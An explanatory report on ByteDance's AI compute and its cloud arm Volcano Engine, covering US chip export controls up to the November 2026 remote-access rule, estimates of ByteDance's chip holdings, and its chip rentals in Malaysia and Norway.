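# ByteDance and Volcano Engine in the US-China compute race and the export-control debate

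## ByteDance's cloud business and the US chip rules

ByteDance is a Chinese internet company that runs the short-video apps Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere. It also develops AI models, runs an AI assistant called Doubao, and sells computing to other firms through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Analysts estimate that ByteDance has more computing power for AI, or compute, than any other Chinese developer, much of it on US-designed chips that it rents abroad. The US government has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022. ByteDance has therefore become a test of whether the restrictions work, and of whether cheap AI services can make up for scarce chips.

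### Who develops, who sells and who shares the chips

ByteDance's Seed team develops its models. The main model family and ByteDance's assistant are both called Doubao. Volcano Engine sells other companies access to the models and to computing capacity. ByteDance also uses chips to choose which videos to show on Douyin and TikTok and to answer users of the Doubao assistant. When Volcano Engine opened its general cloud service in December 2021, it advertised that customers could use idle machines from the pool that runs Douyin. A total count of ByteDance's chips can therefore include those used for video feeds, the assistant, research and cloud customers, without showing how many go to each.

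Volcano Engine's rank in the Chinese market depends on the measure used. The research firm IDC counted tokens, the small pieces of text in which a model's input and output are measured and priced. It ranked Volcano Engine first among China's public clouds for the first half of 2025, with 49.2% of the tokens that large models processed, against 27% for Alibaba Cloud. Omdia, another research firm, measured spending on AI cloud services over the same six months and put Alibaba Cloud ahead, with 35.8% against 14.8% for Volcano Engine. Low prices and very high volume at Volcano Engine would produce that pattern. Both sets of figures are well over a year old, and ByteDance, which is privately held, publishes no regular accounts for its cloud. Alibaba does publish accounts, and its AI cloud and compute services brought in nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion) from July to September 2026, according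 to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

### What the chips are for

To train a model, a developer passes trillions of tokens through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a large run occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer requests. It takes only about two operations per parameter per token, but the work continues as long as the model is in use and grows with every new user.

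A developer short of chips must train smaller models or take longer to train them. It may also have to turn users away, answer them more slowly or offer them a smaller model. Many chips can be used for both training and serving users, so a popular assistant can leave fewer for the next training run. After the US tightened its rules in November 2026, Martin Lau, president of ByteDance's rival Tencent, said that every Chinese company now had less advanced compute to work with. Lau expected this to affect the training timetable for Tencent's next models, ABC News reported.

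Training a model and serving it to users also depend on different parts of a chip. Training needs fast arithmetic and fast links between chips, while generating an answer token by token depends more on how quickly the chip can read its own memory. A rule that limits only arithmetic speed can therefore allow a chip that is poor for training but still good for serving.

### Controls on shipments, 2022 to early 2026

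On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the first broad restrictions on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, continued selling to China by slowing the links while keeping the processing speed.

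The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a second round of export controls on 17 October 2023. They were meant to reinforce limits on China's ability to buy and make chips that BIS later described as "critical for military advantage". The new rules dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on performance density, which is roughly processing power per unit of chip area. According to the National Law Review, this change was meant to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" and combining them.

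The same round extended the controls to Chinese companies' operations abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates the change to November 2023. Since then, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips go to another country. The rule therefore covers a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated the requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, because some exporters might have thought it had lapsed along with the later AI Diffusion Rule.

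That rule came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights (trained parameters) of certain advanced closed models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), another law firm's note, describes the result as a worldwide tiered licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

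Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. It does arithmetic about a seventh as fast as the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, but its memory is faster, which makes it useful for serving models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and defined the requirement by the speed of the chip's memory and links. The government relented that summer and began to grant licences in August.

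A larger concession followed with the H200, an older but much stronger chip. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell chips of this class to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, but kept presumed denial for Chinese-owned firms in other countries. The bureau already set conditions on remote use. It required buyers to screen remote users, and applicants to list any who were in China or seven other jurisdictions, or whose parent company was. By November 2026 Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200, ABC News reported.

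### Use over a network

These rules governed where a chip went and, from late 2023, who received it, but they generally did not govern who used it remotely. This was long-standing policy. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this view, nothing is exported to the customer, who receives neither hardware nor code. A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips, install them near Kuala Lumpur and rent them to a Chinese developer that would have needed a licence to buy them.

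US politicians call Chinese companies' ability to rent chips remotely a loophole. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, distinguishes between renting chips in a third country and renting them in the United States. Both were legal when the analysis appeared in May. Tan finds solid evidence that Chinese companies rent chips in third countries, and names ByteDance and Alibaba among those that do. The evidence that they rent chips in the United States is thin, and Tan supposes that they avoid doing so because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access abroad could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

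BIS had some power over the foreign route, since it could attach conditions to the licences under which chips left the United States. It had little power over the domestic route, because selling a chip to a company operating in the United States is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to address both routes by redefining exports to include remote access to compute. It would also let BIS penalise cloud providers that broke the resulting rules. The House of Representatives passed a 2024 version, which stalled in the Senate, and passed a revised bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

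### The rule of 16 November 2026

The executive branch then acted without a new law. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before public comment. It came into force three days later.

A company now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that they will go into a data centre supplying "a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. These customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if the data centre supplies them indirectly, for example through a reseller. The rule covers the chips themselves, computers that contain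 them and related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. It still applies when a foreign product contains a covered US chip.

"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. About 760 H200s reach the threshold, as do about 330 of the newer B200s from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so chips in several buildings count together if the operator runs them as one networked system.

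The licence requirement can also apply after a chip is sold. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold a year after buying its hardware, its owner or operator must get a licence at that point. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule as written does not ban the trade.

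The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, which BIS considers a lesser threat. Choosing videos for Douyin or TikTok appears to qualify for this exemption, but training a Seed model and serving the Doubao assistant do not seem to. Because ByteDance runs all of these on shared machines, an operator could find it hard to prove what a given chip was being used for.

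A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Some press accounts confused this part with the control on data centres, which applies worldwide. For example, the subheading of TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* referred to remote access in five countries. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule and tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers.

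Its legal basis is the existing Export Administration Regulations, which BIS issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS added a control on the end use of hardware rather than declaring cloud computing an export, so an operator's obligation arises from the chips in its racks. Wiley Rein concludes that the old position on cloud services survives in a much narrower form. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements on the legal status of earlier data centre deployments "significant but contestable".

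The rule's authorship was also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations inferred that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", TechSpot reported. If he is right, Commerce must now decide on licences under a rule it did not want.

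### The argument over controlling the cloud

One argument for such controls is that if a chip is too dangerous to sell to a Chinese company, it makes little sense to rent the company the same chip by the hour, since cloud access is enough to train even the most advanced models. Tan adds that granting or refusing chip licences gives Washington more bargaining power when Chinese firms have no other source of strong chips. When the rule appeared, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, made the security case for it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

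Several objections that Tan collects concern timing. The United States can cut off rented compute by surprise only once, and doing so early gives China more reason to build its own chips. China can also retaliate. It makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry needs, and it restricted rare earth exports in 2025 after Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of Chinese firms. A cutoff would also lose the United States intelligence, because its agencies can compel US cloud providers to hand over information about foreign customers, though nobody outside government can judge how valuable that information is.

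Other objections are practical. Shell companies can hide an owner, and a customer can split a training run among providers. BIS already struggles to police hardware shipments, so most of the checking would fall to cloud operators, some of whom might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. The November rule partly addresses these objections by leaving out small customers and recommender systems. Switching would also be hard for now, since Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export.

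Tan also doubts that individual renters matter much. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers enough to refine a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train one. That may be true of the largest models of 2026, but it understates what a cluster of this size can do. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported training its influential V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, an export version of the H100. A cluster of 2,300 Blackwell B200s would have more than twice the combined processing performance of those H800s. BIS set its threshold low enough to cover either cluster.

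The larger gap is that Chinese companies can rent chips inside the United States. Tan warned in May that controlling only foreign data centres would push them towards doing so. The November rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover a chip that an American cloud company buys and installs in Virginia, though the House bill would.

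## Estimates of how much compute ByteDance has

The most direct estimate covers only ByteDance's Seed team. According to a summary on the news site Digg, Pilz and Khan project in a December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress that Seed will have about 350,000 B300-equivalents at the end of the year, with an 80% interval of 180,000 to 690,000. They put OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.8 million each, and DeepSeek at about 35,000.

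A B300-equivalent is a unit of arithmetic speed. Analysts divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's B300, then multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, uses the same method with the older H100. Many estimates of Chinese compute are in H100-equivalents, so comparing them with B300-equivalents requires a conversion. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the B300 and 989 trillion for the H100. One B300 therefore equals roughly 2.5 H100s, and Seed's 350,000 B300-equivalents equal nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents.

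### Seed and the US developers

By the central estimates, OpenAI has about 5 times as much compute as Seed. The ratio is 2.6 if Seed is at the top of its interval and 10 if it is at the bottom. The uncertainty is wider than this range because the calculation treats OpenAI's 1.8 million as exact. Seed is proportionally closer to OpenAI than to DeepSeek, which has about a tenth of Seed's compute.

US developers' compute is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* models the compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and three other US developers from their disclosed power capacity, financial filings, analysts' estimates and studies of individual data centres. ByteDance discloses much less, which helps explain why the top of Seed's interval is almost four times the bottom.

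Pilz and Khan also estimate that the five largest US developers have on average about 10 times as much compute as the five largest Chinese ones, with an interval of 6 to 18. The gap in memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read their own memory, is only 6.2 times.

The difference comes from the chips that Chinese companies have been able to get. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a count of all the AI chips available to China that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in April 2026, estimates that Chinese buyers got nearly 1.5 million H20s. It counts these as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, even though the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C also compares better with Nvidia's chips on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed, though the gap is smaller. According to the specifications Blablová and Rahman give, it has about 30% of the B300's arithmetic speed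 and 40% of its memory bandwidth.

The ratio of 10 is therefore the better guide for training, and the ratio of 6.2 for generating answers for users. Both are based on manufacturers' specifications. Blablová and Rahman report that the 910C should reach 76% of the H100's speed according to its specifications, but reached only about 60% in DeepSeek's tests. They also describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented, which no conversion into B300s accounts for.

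### Counting by location and by user

By Pilz and Khan's figures, the United States has about 11 times China's compute if chips are counted by location, and 8.1 times if they are counted by the nationality of the company using them. A B300 that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts as Chinese compute only under the second method.

Chinese users may rent about a third as much compute abroad as there is in China, which would be about a quarter of their total. This estimate assumes that the United States has 11 units of compute whether chips are counted by location or by user, and that 1 unit is located in China. For the ratio by user to be 8.1, Chinese users must have about 1.36 units. The estimate is rough because counting by user also changes the US figure, adding chips that US companies use abroad and removing those that foreigners rent in the United States.

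ChinaTalk arrived at a larger share. Its central estimate for China was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of them rented remotely. The rented part was the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This range came from a simulation that randomly drew a possible size for each known cluster and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle, the US cloud company, runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

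A third ratio, based on ownership, is much more lopsided. King (2026) estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that in 2026 China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States, a ratio above 20 to 1. This estimate counts chips that a US cloud company owns in Malaysia as American, whoever rents them. King estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound. The lower bound comes from press reports of known rentals, and the upper bound includes everything on the commercial market except the chips that US frontier labs use.

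Some published ratios mix these methods. The research firm Rhodium Group compares chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. Its *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, puts the ratio at 6 to 1 in 2027, or 12 to 1 if Washington stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws licences for the H200. These measures would double the ratio only if they cut the compute available to Chinese firms by about half.

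A count by user is the better measure of what ByteDance can train and serve today, while a count by location shows what it would keep if foreign data centres cut it off. Pilz and Khan's projection is for the end of December 2026. ByteDance could lose part of that compute seven weeks later, on 17 February 2027, the November rule's deadline for existing foreign data centres.

### What five gigawatts of data centres can hold

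Another way to estimate ByteDance's compute is by data centre capacity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) mapped more than 1,000 data centres in China belonging to over 60 operators. They found a total capacity of more than 24 gigawatts (GW), with about 20 GW more scheduled and another 30 GW announced. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the existing capacity, nearly 5 GW, and rents almost all of it. This figure covers the whole company, including any capacity Volcano Engine sells to its customers.

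The 4.8 GW would be enough to power about 2 million B300s, nearly six times what Pilz and Khan project for Seed, even though their figure includes chips abroad. This estimate assumes 2,400 watts per chip. A B300 draws up to 1,200 watts, and by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a data centre typically draws about twice as much as its AI chips because servers, networks and cooling also need power.

ByteDance has far fewer than 2 million B300s in China. Its data centres also store and stream video for Douyin, run its recommendation systems and host ordinary cloud customers, and much of this work needs no advanced AI chips. A company can also lease a hall long before it fills the racks. Many of the installed AI chips are also less efficient than the B300. Huawei's 910C, for example, performs only about half as many operations per watt.

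Power capacity can be a misleading measure of AI compute, as the national totals show. Everlyn and colleagues expect the United States to have 56 GW at the end of 2026, a little over twice China's capacity, but the US leads by about 11 to 1 in AI chips located in each country. The SemiAnalysis survey does not yet separate AI capacity from the rest, though a breakdown is planned.

The survey does establish that ByteDance has the buildings and electricity for many more chips than it can get. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), ByteDance was in talks in September 2026 over another 5 to 6 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, which would more than double its capacity in China.

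Leasing abroad is smaller, but Everlyn and colleagues expect the large Chinese internet companies to double their leased overseas capacity between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 GW. Neither of their totals includes the hundreds of thousands of chips that these companies rent from Western clouds, such as those in the Oracle cluster in Johor.

### Forecasts that events overtook

Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents during 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be H200s that Chinese companies imported legally, and about 25% would be Huawei Ascends made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips, and Ascends that foreign factories made illegally for Chinese proxies. Grunewald left out rented chips because the user does not acquire them, but also cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that ByteDance's largest cluster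 with Oracle would "perhaps" reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer.

The H200 forecast, which implied imports of nearly 500,000 chips, now looks far too high. In April ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its count because regulators were holding them up. Part of the delay was on the Chinese side. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, notes that Beijing had not approved imports even after Washington relaxed its controls. By November Nvidia was no longer shipping the chip. If no H200s arrived, the rest of Grunewald's forecast comes to about 128,000 B300-equivalents, below the bottom of the interval.

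Buying H200s under US licences would have added little to ByteDance's compute, even if the trade had worked. King writes that the licences reportedly allowed each customer 75,000 chips, equivalent to about 30,000 B300s. That is less than a tenth of the central estimate of Seed's compute. The Oracle cluster alone could supply eight times as much as the licensed H200s.

The table puts the main estimates into B300-equivalents, using the rate of 2.5 H100s to one B300.

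| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan, end of 2026 | Compute available to Seed | 350,000 | 180,000 to 690,000 (80%) |
| Grunewald, summer 2026 | Largest Oracle cluster used by ByteDance | 250,000 | none given |
| Grunewald, during 2026 | New chips acquired by all of China | 320,000 | 150,000 to 600,000 (90%) |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | All chips in China or rented by Chinese firms | 1.1 million | 0.7 to 1.9 million (90%) |
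| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | The rented part of that total | 0.4 million | 0.24 to 0.72 million |

The first two rows do not fully agree. If the Oracle cluster reached 250,000 and Seed had all of it, Seed would have only about 100,000 elsewhere. At the bottom of Pilz and Khan's interval, Seed would have less compute in total than the cluster. That low estimate could still be right if the cluster is smaller than SemiAnalysis expected, or if other parts of ByteDance use much of it.

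### Whether ByteDance is the largest in China

There is a good case that ByteDance has the largest concentration of compute in China, if that means the total one developer can use at home and abroad. On the central estimates, Seed has ten times as much compute as DeepSeek. If the top five US developers average about 1.8 million, the figure given for OpenAI and Anthropic, then the top five Chinese developers average about 180,000, and Seed has nearly two fifths of the Chinese developers' combined total.

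The claim is much weaker for chips inside China. ChinaTalk sorts those chips by how they entered the country or who made them, not by who has them now, so it doesn't estimate ByteDance's share. ByteDance certainly had a large stock at one time. The South China Morning Post wrote in April 2025 that Tencent and Alibaba had reportedly bought Nvidia chips from it that year, but those sales also moved chips to its rivals. Since then, much of its best hardware has been abroad. Huawei and Alibaba both design their own AI chips, and no published count rules out that one of them now has more chips inside the country than ByteDance.

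A company can have a large total amount of compute without having a large single site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Cottier's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. ByteDance's largest known cluster is in Malaysia.

ByteDance clearly leads China in leased power. It is the biggest tenant in the SemiAnalysis survey, and 凤凰网 places it ahead of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. ByteDance rents nearly all of its capacity, so it is not the biggest owner. The state telecom carriers together own about a third of the country's capacity.

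### Accounts, users and idle chips

Analysts cannot start from ByteDance's accounts as they do with its listed rivals. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together reported $20 billion of capital spending in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and Everlyn and colleagues believe ByteDance spends more than any of them. But outsiders know ByteDance's budget only from leaks. Feng (2026) relied on unnamed sources for the size of the increase reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. Even an exact budget would exclude most of the compute ByteDance uses in Johor, because it rents those chips from Oracle, which bought them.

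How ByteDance divides its chips is just as unclear, and no estimate isolates Volcano Engine's share. Advertising and search also use some of them, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. Recommendation may need fewer advanced chips than its scale implies. A second ChinaTalk count, published under the same title a day after the first, adds up the work that Chinese AI systems do. It includes only 30,000 H100-equivalents for the recommendation systems of Douyin and several large rivals combined, partly because much of this work runs on other hardware. That is about 3% of what Pilz and Khan project for Seed alone, though Nick Corvino, who made the count, lists recommendation among the hardest workloads to estimate.

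Corvino's count also depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be in use. The workloads implied that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. Corvino assumed that only 20% of the chips China had bought were working at any moment, since others were in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs. Dividing by 20% gave 2.8 million, almost exactly the total from the first count. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would have given 1.9 million, so the match between the two counts is weaker support for that total than it looks.

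Pilz and Khan estimate how much compute Seed has available, which limits how much work it can do. If Seed kept 350,000 B300-equivalents busy 30% of the time, it would get no more done than a rival that kept 175,000 busy 60% of the time.

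## How ByteDance got its chips, and what that says about the controls

ByteDance gets AI chips mainly by buying them for data centres in China and by renting others that foreign companies own and run abroad. Company filings and official records cover only a small part of this supply. Journalists citing unnamed sources have reported most of the rest, and nearly all the reports describe ByteDance as a whole.

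### Chips for data centres in China

ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, two of its employees told The Information, a US technology news site. The company was racing to secure computing power for more than a billion users in case Washington restricted supply further. The Information also reported that Chinese regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed the report late that year.

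The ban was part of a wider campaign. In August 2025 regulators asked Chinese companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips, and later that year the government told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese ones. The reported ban on ByteDance covers new sites, so the company could presumably keep running the Nvidia chips it already had.

Washington, by contrast, approved sales of the H200 in December 2025. Over the next six months the Commerce Department cleared shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent's total is double the 75,000-per-customer limit that King cited, though it may include more than one kind of chip. If ByteDance had approval for 150,000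 H200s and received them all, they would provide as much compute as about 60,000 B300s, a sixth of the central estimate for Seed.

Despite the approval, nothing on the public record shows a large delivery of H200s to ByteDance. In June 2026 eWeek described H200 shipments as stalled, and they had stopped by November. Some chips seem to have reached China, since a blacklisted Chinese university with military ties reportedly bought H200s in October.

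ByteDance was interested enough in the H200 to suggest changes to the draft US conditions of sale early in 2026, as did Alibaba. The House committee disclosed this after four members of Congress questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, behind closed doors for nearly nine hours on 2 December. Commerce had sent the draft to Nvidia, and Teter collected the two companies' comments and relayed their position in a call with US agencies, according to The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026).

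The final conditions included tests of the chips before export, a cap on Chinese purchases at half the volume sold to US customers, and safeguards against military use. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the suggestions. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), the department replied that its officials routinely discuss proposed conditions with licence applicants. That explains why Commerce consulted Nvidia, but it is a weaker explanation for comments from ByteDance, one of the customers whose purchases the conditions were meant to limit.

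Meanwhile ByteDance was buying Chinese chips. Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post in June that the company had bought "tens of thousands" of AI processors at a favourable price from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Shanghai chipmaker. Liu cited two unnamed sources, who also said that ByteDance was talking to other small suppliers. ByteDance was considering such chips for its cloud infrastructure, so this domestic purchase has the clearest link to Volcano Engine. ByteDance is also reportedly designing its own inference chips, and it signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the Chinese memory maker CXMT, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (2026).

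Money is not ByteDance's main obstacle to getting chips. Bloomberg reported in May that the company was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion in 2026, compared with roughly $25 billion in 2025, and planned to fund most of it from profits. Aesop Academy (2026), which relayed the report, added that a deal for millions of chips from the US company Qualcomm was in the works.

### Chips abroad

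ByteDance's best-known rental after the Oracle cluster in Johor is also in Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal reported that Aolani, a small cloud company, would install 500 racks of 72 Nvidia chips each for ByteDance's research and development. These 36,000 B200s would cost about $2.5 billion. They would be equivalent to roughly 33,000 B300s, which is a little under a tenth of the central estimate for Seed and about 110 times the November rule's threshold.

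The Journal's account relied on people familiar with the arrangements. Aolani confirmed only that it had about $100 million of hardware, so the plan called for a 25-fold expansion, and it was unclear who would pay for it. Aolani had been leasing H100s to ByteDance since February 2025. Nvidia defended such arrangements on the record, telling Tom's Hardware that the rules "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries" (*China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*). ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

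A smaller rental in Norway is much better documented, because the British cloud company Nscale filed papers for a US stock market listing. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reported in September that Nscale's customer was Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring rented 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord and supplied about $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025. Macquarie, which lent $105 million towards the project, required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and to report suspicious configurations. The prospectus did not name ByteDance and mentioned Spring only in an appendix, according to *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026).

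Nscale's Chinese business may be much larger than that filing suggests. On 1 December the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Nscale had about $3 billion in compute leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent (relayed in AIAIAI.FYI, *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, 2026). ByteDance's share of that sum is unknown.

The table sorts the main claims by who stands behind them.

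| Supply | Reported size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale, Glomfjord | 2,304 B200s | Nscale's filing |
| US approvals for all Chinese buyers, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 chips | House committee |
| Largest Oracle cluster used by ByteDance | 250,000 B300-equivalents | SemiAnalysis estimate |
| Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | Unnamed people |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Tens of thousands of chips | Two unnamed people |
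| ByteDance's Nvidia purchases in 2025 | Largest in China | Two unnamed employees |

Only one ByteDance rental in the table is backed by a company filing, and it is by far the smallest. The figure for the Oracle cluster, which affects the total most, comes only from an analyst's estimate.

### What followed the November rule

Chinese companies had some warning of the rule. In August, BIS was already mapping how they rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days before the rule came out, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity while they still could. That report relied on three unnamed people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026).

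Within two days of the rule's release, banks paused a $480 million loan for chips that ByteDance was going to use, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China's ByteDance* (2026). The borrower appears to be Aolani, because 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) says banks were asking extra questions about a loan of the same size to that company. If the money was for the Malaysian cluster, it would have covered about a fifth of the cost. 中财网 also reports that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, suspended its planned US listing.

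*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November four loans totalling $7.8 billion were delayed, faced further reviews or lacked lenders, though nobody had reported a cancellation. A $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres made up most of that sum. Lenders had also begun to ask borrowers for proof of a US export licence before releasing money for chips, The News International reported on 4 December in *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026).

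Nscale now needs a US licence to keep serving ByteDance from Norway and Iceland. Glomfjord's 2,304 chips alone are about seven times the threshold. Nscale declined to comment, citing the quiet period before its listing. Existing data centres have until February to get a licence, so the delays so far mainly affect chips that ByteDance hoped to use later, not those it already rents.

Four people told Reuters that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are also moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers (ChinaTechNews, *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips and to keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer. The three companies haven't decided how much to move, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Tencent had planned to spend at least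 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and may move up to half of that budget.

They may struggle to spend the money. The sources said Chinese factories could not keep up with demand, and the November rule made it harder for Chinese designers to use factories abroad. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, suspended some of those designers' orders. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, so some of the money that would have paid for Nvidia chips may not go into AI.

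The rule affected smaller developers sooner. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million rental in Indonesia and warned that losing foreign compute could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Chips would be only part of the reason, because US developers are also trying to stop distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the chip restrictions and the efforts to stop distillation as a joint threat.

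### Did the controls hold ByteDance back?

Supporters of the controls can read ByteDance's rentals as a sign that the controls worked. A company with tens of billions of dollars in profit and nearly 5 GW of data centre capacity in China would have little reason to put its best chips in Malaysia and Norway if it could import them. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, does not discuss ByteDance's rentals but argues more generally that China could not make up for the chips it was unable to buy. It estimates that even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, far more than most analysts expected, their total computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

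Pilz and Khan's estimates fit this reading, since the US lead is still 8.1 to 1 with all of China's rented chips included.

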